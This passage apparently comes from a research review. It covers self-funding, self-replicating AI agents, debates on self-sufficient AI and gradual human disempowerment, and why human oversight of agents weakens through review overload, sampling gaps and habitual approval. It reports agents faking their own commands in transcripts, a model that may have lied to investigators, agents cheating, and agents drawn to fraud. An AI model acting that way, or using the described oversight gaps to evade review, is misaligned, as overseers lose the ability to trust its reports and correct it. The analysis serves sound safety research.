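(r − c)T/S

successors. With r = 12, c = 10, T = 60 and S = 100, that comes to 2 × 60/100 = 1.2. A hundred such agents would leave 120 successors, and those would leave 144. Small changes in earnings make a large difference after ten generations, or 600 days:

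| Earnings per day | Successors per agent | What 100 agents become after 600 days |
|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | 1.2 | 619 |
| $11.67 | 1.0 | 100 |
| $11.50 | 0.9 | 35 |
| $11.00 | 0.6 | Fewer than one |

To replace itself, an agent has to earn its running costs plus S/T, the cost of starting a copy divided by the agent's lifetime, which comes to $1.67 a day. An agent that earns $11 a day more than covers its running costs but falls short of this total, so its line eventually dies out. At $12 a day, an agent can afford a copy every 50 days and lasts for 60, so it narrowly replaces itself. Qu and colleagues describe the same condition as a race in which agents have to start copies faster than others shut them down.

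The calculation assumes that each agent earns the same amount however many agents there are. Suppose instead that customers spend $12,000 a day on this kind of work and the agents share it equally. A thousand agents earn $12 each. At about 1,029 agents, each earns $11.67 and can only just replace itself, so growth that looked exponential stops after an increase of 3%.

Cheaper computing would raise the limit without removing it. If c fell from $10 to $5, the population could grow to 1,800 before earnings dropped to $6.67 and growth stopped again. For growth to continue, costs would have to keep falling or agents would have to find new things to sell. Agents can do the latter to some extent, since the models in Andon Labs' trial came up with their own products, but two of the 15 businesses brought in about 80% of the revenue.

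Some people expect self-funding agents to start evolving. An agent that earns more than it spends survives, and with enough savings it can copy itself. Each copy inherits its parent's best methods and adds its own, until the agents spread into one trade after another. They think this could happen within months.

Agents that earn between $10 and $11.67 survive for a while but never multiply. It is also uncertain whether new agents would inherit the behavior of earlier ones, because inheritance relies on notes. In Vaid's experiments, a new agent that received only another agent's notes picked up little of that agent's habit of cheating.

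Evolution could still happen without rapid growth. Suppose one family of agents finds a way to run on $8 a day per agent instead of $10. Each agent then needs to earn only $9.67 a day to replace itself, so the family keeps growing until it has pushed earnings down to that level. The agents that still cost $10 a day lose money and disappear. The population ends up at about 1,241, roughly a quarter more than the original thousand, and customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. The surviving agents would be better at making money, but nobody would have checked whether their methods were honest.

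Simulations suggest that agents might trade with one another. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to stay in operation began to produce goods, exchange resources and give each other temporary support without being told to. However, the researchers had provided the opportunities to produce. Real agents would have to find paying customers, which most have failed to do so far.

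### Why ordinary businesses might get there first

If an agent can earn $12 a day at a cost of $10, a company can run a thousand of the same agents and keep the profit. Unlike agents with no owner, a company can open bank accounts, sign contracts and borrow money, and it does not need to hide. Suppose these advantages reduce its running cost per agent to $9 a day and its set-up cost to $50. It can then replace its agents as long as each earns $9.83 a day. If companies keep expanding until earnings fall close to that level, an agent that costs $10 a day to run cannot break even.

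Companies have a strong incentive to let AI agents rent their own servers. An owner whose agent makes money will want more copies of it, and will sooner or later let the agent rent the extra servers itself. These agents would be much like self-sovereign agents, except that a person could still turn them off.

Qu and colleagues think some developers would give up that control anyway, because an agent that can move between hosts is less vulnerable to a website suspending its account. They also expect people to release agents as experiments, as happened with Bitcoin, and they argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow trade or part of the time. These arguments make it likely that a few such agents will exist, but they do not explain how the agents would win customers from cheaper companies.

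The objection is weakest where legitimate firms would not compete. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may learn that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. Human criminals with their own agents would still compete for that income.

It would be only partly reassuring if the first groups of AI agents to keep themselves running were ordinary businesses with human owners. An owner who never checks what the agents do could stop them but might not, particularly once the owner relies on the income. And if many companies automate and trade mainly with each other, human ownership may provide little control.

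### What self-sufficient AI would require

AI agents that can pay for repairs still need someone to do them. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI, which would not need people at all, as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

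Just staying switched on would be a huge task for a group of AI agents. Robots would have to maintain the power grid, the data centres and each other. To grow, the group would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house them. As materials ran short, it would need to invent replacements.

The definition depends on what people have built, as well as on how capable the models are. A model that could run a power plant does not count if people still run all the power plants. Cotra considers this gap between what models can do and what they are used for minor, because companies in the AI industry would race to automate their own work as soon as they could. Cotra expects physical bottlenecks and regulation to delay this by no more than a couple of years.

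At the start of 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful but disagree about why.

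Lee's objection starts with the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. This is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, as self-driving cars were. If so, better models could make existing robots useful. Cotra admits that robot hands may be inadequate too, and wants to know whether anyone could build a good one for $100 million. Lee grants that people could partly compensate for clumsy hands by fitting machines with bigger knobs.

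Recent progress somewhat supports Cotra's view. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that lets companies adapt a general-purpose model to their own robots. Each new job takes less data and effort than before. But someone still has to collect the data and adapt the model, so robots are far from being able to enter an unfamiliar factory and start fixing things.

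Repair is the more serious problem. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. If another robot needs two days to fix it, two-sevenths of all the robots' work goes into repairs. If the repair takes seven days, the robots spend all their time repairing each other. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Cotra answers that AI systems might skip this stage by inventing small, self-replicating machines that work more like living things. That would solve the problem, but it replaces a hard engineering task with an unknown technology that Lee thinks could take decades to develop.

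Lee also expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Starship's delivery robots worked well on sidewalks six years before the debate, but they are still not everywhere. Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If today's models count as good enough and output doubles every year, people can extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels.

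Cotra's and Lee's numbers are closer than they seem. If factories started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled production annually, there would be about 20 million robots after ten years and over 100 million after 13, assuming none wore out. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore holds if 20 million robots are enough or if production more than doubles each year. Lee mostly doubts the starting point, because robots that break down every week should not be counted.

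Lee's last objection concerns tacit knowledge, which people have but never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this kind of work because chip factories cannot keep up with demand. If something unexpected came up, a sufficiently capable system could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

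Lee is not sure that automation would speed up these factories much, since machines probably do most of the routine work already. Cotra's reply is plausible for chipmaking, where the profits would be enormous. It is less convincing for the thousands of obscure parts and chemicals that chipmakers also need, because making each one takes unwritten know-how and automating it would be less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these, so the answer again depends on how capable the robots are. Agents would also have to remember for years what they learned, and Mona's failure to keep track of its gloves suggests they might struggle to do so.

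Lee says rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest that Lee's view is wrong. Cotra would move the forecast to a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years.

### Agents with human workers

AI systems could keep themselves running much sooner if they had people to do what robots cannot. Cotra describes a population of AI systems that depends on about a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI systems' instructions. The workers would not need to understand chipmaking because the AI systems would have that expertise.

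Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Robots might do 99% of a job in a Chilean copper mine and still need a person on site for the rest. The same goes for logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect cables, and one person cannot be in all these places. Cotra thinks millions of robots might bring the number of people down to thousands. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee does not object.

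AI agents already direct human workers on a very small scale. Mona sends the café's baristas instructions through Slack, a messaging service, and some websites let agents hire people for errands. But the clerk at the shop in San Francisco is far from a worker who follows an AI's instructions through an earpiece. Luna has mistaken the cover of an electrical fitting for a stray coaster and repeatedly asks the clerk to pick it up. The clerk sometimes ignores Luna's requests and told *IEEE Spectrum*, according to Slashdot, that it is "almost like I'm running the store".

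The number of people that AI systems need matters for control. Cotra points out that if they needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, they could coerce enough people or recruit volunteers. Agents that are not hostile could pay wages instead, and they would not have to wait until the number was small. Tens of millions of workers could stop such a system by refusing to work, but they would first have to notice that they were all part of it. Someone paid to replace a cable in Chile has no particular reason to ask whether a person or an agent ordered the repair.

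## The argument that competition removes people from the economy

If companies keep handing work to AI agents to keep up with competitors, even agents that cannot yet run a shop at a profit could displace people. The argument does not require any agent to want power or any group of agents to hide. Three essays from 2016 to 2021 developed it for companies, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended it to culture and the state.

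### From the ascended economy to the production web

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm, because both changes raise profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every step makes business sense, but by the end the company no longer serves anything a person wanted.

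The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was more concerned with what AI systems learn to pursue. In Sam Clarke's short summary of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), AI systems gradually take over important tasks such as running companies and enforcing the law, and at first most people become much richer. But developers have trained the systems on goals that are easy to measure, such as positive feedback from an operator, and these turn out to differ from what people want. Christiano describes a second danger, in which training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. In the comments, he agreed with the researcher Carl Shulman that robot armies are an important part of this second story, so that story falls outside the non-hostile scenario.

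Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued that the cause is competition between companies. Critch's 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a "production web". The web begins with software that reads a company's accounts, messages and schedules and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct staff without them. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and those that hold back fall behind.

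The most automated companies negotiate and close deals faster, so they trade more and more with each other. Construction and power companies join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group can supply all its own needs. (Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines could do this.) One company develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

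For a while people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Suing is difficult because competition law requires evidence that consumers are worse off, and they are not. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies, whose facilities are everywhere and well defended. The companies keep producing until they have used up or ruined the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

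### Why it may not matter who does what

Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Governments cannot shut the web down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

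In the fastest version, programs that trade by themselves in a digital currency divide up the Earth's surface little more than a year after their first release. Along the way, armed drones pressure some national leaders to cooperate, so this version clearly fails the test of non-hostility. The slower versions come closer to passing it.

These versions share what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", a pattern that tends to recur whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is an example. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still ends up at the restaurant.

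Such a process needs something to pull it back on course after a disturbance, and in the production web that is competition. If one company keeps its managers, a rival without them takes its customers. OpenAI's message boards worked a little like this. When agents ignored the first mailbox, another agent reinvented it, and new coordinators appeared after earlier ones stopped.

If Critch is right, correcting or shutting down one company's agents will not be enough. When a group is walking to a restaurant, for example, it can be easier to persuade everyone to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. Critch therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each agent care about people's interests. Critch also thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as the routines that keep unusually reliable organisations safe.

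Adding a person to the process may not interrupt it either. Critch imagines two countries that each build a system to detect an attack. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, a team watches a screen and has public orders to retaliate if it shows an attack. A false alarm starts the same war in both versions.

Critch's argument is hard to disprove because it predicts an outcome that could be reached by any route. If engineers lost their jobs before managers did, a forecast that managers would go first would be wrong, but Critch's claim would survive. The part about competition is still testable. If Critch is right, companies in crowded markets should stop requiring human approval sooner than monopolies that use the same software.

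### Four premises

The argument needs four claims to hold:

1. Replacing people makes firms faster or cheaper.
2. Firms that keep people lose ground.
3. Automated firms come to deal mainly with each other.
4. Owners, customers and regulators then lose the practical power to redirect them.

AI systems have some advantages over employees that don't depend on greater intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing, while people need years of training. Employers also have to pay people a minimum wage, make social security contributions and meet safety standards, but few equivalent requirements apply to AI. When people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them learn to do it, which makes automation more likely.

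The pressure to remove people also grows as automation spreads. Suppose employees take nine hours to fill an order and a manager takes another hour to approve it. Dropping the approval saves 10% of the time. Once agents do the employees' work in six minutes, the approval takes up 60 of the remaining 66 minutes, so dropping it makes the firm 11 times as fast. A share trader would gain a lot from that speed, but a bakery that needs its flour by tomorrow would gain almost nothing.

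Firms may also benefit from keeping people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises a model in which AI replaces the skill of carrying out improvements but makes human judgement about what to improve more valuable. The winning firms would then use both AI and people. Records of Claude Code use fit this for now, since users still made most of the planning decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) likewise expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. But it warns that such a team could win while producing work that reflects human values less well, so employing people does not guarantee human control.

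Firms that keep people could lose ground gradually or suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms mathematically. In one case, firms mix people and machines, and the human share falls smoothly as AI improves. In another, some firms use only people and others use only machines. Small improvements in AI may then change little until machine production becomes cheaper, when the human firms can disappear all at once. In this second case, a government that waited for a gradual decline before acting would get no warning.

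But laws can stop firms from losing ground when they keep people involved. A café that pays the minimum wage does not lose out to one that pays less if the law binds both. A rule that a person must approve large purchases could work the same way. Critch replies that countries compete too, and Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. This is a serious problem when regulating software firms, which can easily move abroad, but a much smaller one for cafés, which have to be near their customers.

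Automated firms might prefer to deal with each other because they would not have to wait for people to respond. That alone would not remove people from the economy. A flour mill that sells only to bakeries still depends on people wanting bread. Household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so automated firms would need another source of demand to do without people.

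Alexander suggests that two automated companies could be each other's customers. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. Alexander then raises the objection that the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one, so it could form only by accident.

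Small accidents of this kind do happen. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million, though nobody had to buy it. Long supply chains could also cause the problem. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the people it serves, with each layer doing something slightly different from what the one below wants. If each layer preserved 99% of the purpose and the errors compounded, only 37% would be left at the end. If some errors cancelled out, or customers complained along the way, much more would be left.

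The last premise is that shareholders could still vote, customers could still shop elsewhere and regulators could still issue orders, but this might no longer change much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from effective influence, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain influence. The bakery chain that could not change its own delivery timetable had lost influence, but not permanently, because it could have bought its flour elsewhere and started again.

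But owners have a strong reason to notice when a company stops working for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies through which AI agents would act in law, and considers the objection that these would speed up human disempowerment. It replies that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that an A-corp's human owner would be reluctant to let an AI spend the company's assets on aims of its own. If the agents are also loyal and honest, the owner can ask them what is going on.

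### Can loyal companies form a whole that nobody wants?

In the comments on Critch's essay, critics asked why a company that was aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it did what they wanted, would pursue production for its own sake. They argued that such a company might automate everything and reinvest nearly all its profits, but its shareholders would still own the proceeds. A loyal automated chief executive could warn the board that things were going wrong. If food or oxygen ran short, such executives would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. One critic concluded that the agents in the story fail their own users, which is the ordinary problem of alignment and has little to do with the number of agents.

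Critch's story partly supports the critics, because the companies' real objectives in it are opaque results of training. Critch agreed that the companies are imperfectly aligned, but replied that no one should expect perfect alignment. Alignment comes in degrees, and tiny shortfalls add up over many decisions.

Critch also explained how a loyal executive could stop consulting its board. At first the board meets regularly with the executive to correct its course. Then the board finds that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but any board that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. The boards all end up with less control than they wanted, even though every executive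 obeyed its board.

Managers who are perfectly loyal to their companies' owners can still produce a result that none of the owners want. Suppose 1,000 companies share a river, and each can build a plant that earns its owners $1 million. Each plant does $2 million of damage, spread equally among the owners of all 1,000 companies. A company's owners bear only $2,000 of the damage from their own plant, so a loyal manager builds it. If every company builds one, each company's owners gain $1 million and lose $2 million.

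The critics would answer that loyal managers would look for a deal, since all the owners would be $1 million better off if nobody built. Critch accepts that this is a failure to bargain and thinks people should work on preventing such failures. Competition law makes that awkward, because it often forbids rivals to agree to produce less or more slowly. The language models that kept prices high without discussing it might also be good at holding back from building, but a regulator might have trouble distinguishing that restraint from the kind that keeps prices high.

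The critics doubted that automated companies would cooperate with one another better than their owners could. They asked why American manufacturers would share their best methods with Chinese ones when selling those methods would make more money. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But the owners would want that deal too, so it does not show how the companies would come to overpower their owners.

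Critch is right that well-behaved parts can form a whole that no one controls, as the examples of the boards and the river show. But the critics are also right that this does not explain why people die in the end. For that to happen, people would have to be unable to reach a deal even as the drinking water ran out, although loyal agents had warned them and every owner wanted to live. That failure would be much easier to believe if the agents were disloyal.

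### What it costs to keep people

Critch expects companies that care only about acquiring more resources to outgrow those that spend some of their resources on people. One critic replied that this would happen extremely slowly. If one person saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99%, the critic said, that person's share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

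The loss is actually smaller. Assume that all income comes from investments, everyone earns the same return, and wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved. While the economy grows by a factor of G, someone who saves a fraction s ends up with

G^(s/0.99 − 1)

times their original share. With G = 10,000 and s = 0.95, that is 10,000^(−0.0404), or about 0.69. The person loses roughly a third of their share, not half. To lose half, they would have to save only 91.5%, or the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold.

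The same formula gives a very different result for people who save as little as they do now. The critic puts the world's current saving rate at 25%.

| Share of income saved | Growth in own wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 1.00 |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 0.69 |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 0.11 |
| 50% | 105-fold | 0.01 |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.001 |

People who kept saving 25% of their income would be ten times richer but have almost no influence. They could save more as they got richer, though. Someone who spends 75% of their income today could spend the same amount and save 95% once their income had grown 15-fold. The critic adds that taxes usually move far more money from high savers to low savers than this difference in saving does.

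Human oversight can be treated as a cost in the same way. Suppose companies that keep people in charge earn 9.6% a year while others earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. This is about the same as saving 95% instead of 99%, so the careful companies keep about 69% of their share. If oversight cut their return to 5%, they would keep only 1%. Whether firms lose ground by keeping people therefore depends heavily on what those people cost, which neither side measured.

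Critch accepted that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but worried about the early years. One group within a country might put efficiency before human values, give the country an advantage over its rivals, and force them to copy it. The critic asked where that advantage would come from, if not from a willingness to use AI that others thought unsafe. Critch's answer was mainly about culture and failed bargains. The savings formula leaves out both, along with war and theft. Critch and the critic agreed that competition could lead to war.

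### When the economy, culture and the state weaken together

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that the economy, culture and the state work fairly well for people because these systems need people to function. People steer them deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence simply because they are needed. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens. This can happen even if every AI system does what its immediate user asks and none of them coordinate. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a broader concept than the production web.

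Wages give people the money to influence what companies make. Workers have received around 60% of US output for over a century. If that share fell towards zero, people might still live well on investments or state payments, but they would direct a shrinking part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities, because AI companies would outbid them for land and energy.

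Ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed the communities that held it usually died with them. This limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about it, their articles became training data, and later models from other companies could easily adopt the same character.

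States need people to pay taxes, work in government and serve as police and soldiers. Rulers have to consider that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that gets its revenue from AI companies to today's oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. Such a state could still hold elections, but its rulers would have less reason to care about the results.

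Kulveit and colleagues question whether the three systems would protect each other. For example, governments could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their wages, but the researchers argue that people would then rely on the state just when it stopped needing them. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying against the tax, as tobacco firms did against health rules.

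This is the most original part of the argument, but it does not show that the systems must fail together. They could also support each other, since they start out working fairly well. For example, voters who still have money and a free press can demand a tax that helps them keep their money. The outcome depends on whether people act before or after they lose their bargaining power, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how long that loss would take.

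### Replies from 2025 and 2026

The researcher Tom Davidson wrote the main critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, in 2025. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they will still own the companies. If AI systems do not own property, all the income goes to people. If AI systems earn wages, competition between copies could push their wages down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture, and could choose films and friends that were good for them.

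Most people own little capital, so this would leave a small group with enormous wealth. Davidson considers that a real danger but doubts that this group would lose power as well. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and if their AI advisers were honest, they would hear about the problem in time. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as a few people seizing power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

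Defenders of the argument answer that ownership protects people only as far as the state enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but people who depend entirely on investments would have no other income to fall back on. Defenders add that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost its power to entrepreneurs.

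The two sides also disagree about whether formal power lasts. Defenders of the argument note that the British tax office still collects money in the King's name, although the King has no say in how much or what for. This example shows that a ruler can have authority without influence, but it is a poor precedent for losing influence quietly, because British kings noticed what was happening and resisted. One sceptic points out that Parliament had to fight and behead Charles I, and later drove out James II.

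Davidson also questions whether the conditions for gradual disempowerment could last. It requires AI that is loyal enough not to seize power but not loyal enough to protect people's interests. Davidson argues that, given years, people would use such AI to build better-aligned AI, or find out that it was worse than they thought. Shulman made the same objection to Christiano in 2019. The objection is strong if making AI more loyal is mostly a technical problem, but weaker if companies don't want to make it more loyal, for example because customers prefer an assistant that flatters them. Davidson's own best case for the argument relies on a similar preference, with people coming to dislike hearing the truth about where things are heading.

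In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit and colleagues and expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power even if each AI system serves its user. A commenter on the article's LessWrong copy replied that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off, would solve this problem. Corrigibility would certainly help, but the executives in Critch's example were also corrigible, and their boards used that control to tell them to hurry.

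Jedlička (2026) makes a different, sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technology. People's beliefs about AI will also affect what happens, much as customers who think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before it arrives.

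Jedlička's complaint that the story contains little conflict is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They ask why people would not simply notice the process and stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Even so, the prospect of resistance makes a smooth decline less likely. Strikes, bans or a change of government could slow automation in one country and drive it to another, or reverse it altogether.

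Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish and make mistakes, and well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want. A patient loses nothing by letting a good surgeon operate, but the patient can choose another surgeon next time. Whether delegating decisions to AI disempowers people depends on whether they can take those decisions back.

### How far firms run without people now

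No company in the evidence so far resembles a member of the production web. The McKinsey and Genpact surveys count firms that use agents, not firms that could do without people. The agent-run businesses at Andon Labs came closest to a direct test, and nearly all of them lost money. Automated businesses in these trades are not yet cheap, so they have not driven out human competitors.

The evidence for the first premise is stronger for single tasks. At OpenAI, for example, agents finish a growing share of researchers' tasks without human help. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports increasingly visible evidence that AI is replacing workers, especially those early in their careers. This can reduce a firm's wage bill without giving its agents more influence over the firm's decisions. But it could still weaken human control later, because the junior staff being replaced would have learned to supervise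 the agents.

There is very little evidence that firms fall behind competitors by keeping people in charge. A useful study would compare the growth of similar companies that do and do not require human approval. VentureBeat's survey provides only weak evidence against the argument. It found that firms became less willing over the summer to let agents change live systems without a person's approval, so even if competition was pushing them to remove people, many seem to have thought they could wait.

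## Why human oversight can weaken though no one attacks it

A company can decide to keep people in charge of its AI agents and still lose control of the agents. The people who review the agents' work may have too much to check, approve requests out of habit, or gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes. The company may also gain more from leaving the agents alone than from fixing these problems.

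### Too many actions to review

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 20 consequential actions an hour, such as making a payment or changing a customer's record. If a person spends one minute reviewing each action, an hour's worth takes about 333 hours to review, so the company needs about 333 reviewers at once. To cover nights and weekends, it would need about 1,400 people working 40 hours a week. At $30 an hour, review would cost $10 per agent per hour, about ten times what MiniMax says it costs to run its M2.5 model. If the agents worked twice as fast, the company would need twice as many reviewers.

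Most companies would look for a way to review less. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe OpenAI's method in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where agents can work without asking permission. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. In four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask a person. Companies could also review only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, though the share among consequential actions is probably higher.

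The table applies these figures to the company's 20,000 actions an hour.

| What people review | Reviewers needed at once | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, for one minute | 333 | Problems that take more than a minute to see |
| A random 5% of actions | 17 | 95% of one-off mistakes |
| One five-minute summary per agent per hour | 83 | Steps the summary leaves out, and harm done before it arrives |
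| Actions that leave the sandbox (7.2%) | 24 | Harm done inside the sandbox |
| Irreversible actions (0.8%) | 3 | Damage that builds up from many small, reversible actions |
| Cases where an agent stops to ask (0.03%) | 0.1, or six minutes of work an hour | Whatever the automated reviewer wrongly allows |

Sampling works well for mistakes that agents repeat. Reviewers who check 5% of actions have an even chance of seeing a mistake by the 14th time it happens, and a 95% chance by the 59th. But a single payment to a fraudster goes unreviewed 19 times out of 20. Sampling is especially weak at catching harm that comes from coordination. If three agents' actions do harm only in combination, the chance that the sample contains all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Reviewers could instead pick one customer's account and look at everything agents did to it that day, but each review would take much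 longer.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together, but the groups can get too big. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 55% said that large changes were difficult to review. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents. Finished code also doesn't show everything an agent did while writing it, such as reading a file of passwords, yet only 20% of the developers logged or audited agents' actions.

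### Investigators who needed AI to read

The three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days and far more transcripts than they could read. There were roughly 1,300, and if they averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The real average may have been higher. Wijk and colleagues gave the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. The agents used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided.

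The analysis agents then produced well over a thousand pages of their own. Their reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but a few lines from a transcript made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to trust much of the analysis.

The investigators give three reasons for concern. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and others probably remain. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the attackers seem better-intentioned or more impressive than they were. And Sol could have lied, since it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have.

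The records were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked some of their own actions, appearing to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But nobody had that time, so the choice was between a partly unreliable account and almost none. Companies that run large groups of agents will often face this choice. OpenAI already has an AI system review every code change made inside the company.

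### Approving out of habit

People who review actions one at a time approve nearly all of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users are willing to say no to Claude, since they reject 39% of the plans it presents.

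Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the reviewers who sample 5% of actions caught only 13.6% of the mistakes they sampled, a mistake would have to happen about 100 times, not 14, before they had an even chance of catching it.

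An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding a person would have raised that to just 89.6%, because the testers caught only six commands that the check allowed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Neither point explains why testers did worse as sessions went on. Habit would explain the decline, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

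Wu and colleagues found that developers who reviewed agents' code carefully were not reliably more careful when approving agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who had not (43%). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved most kinds of action without close review more often than others did. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the overall pattern is more informative than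 the exact percentages.

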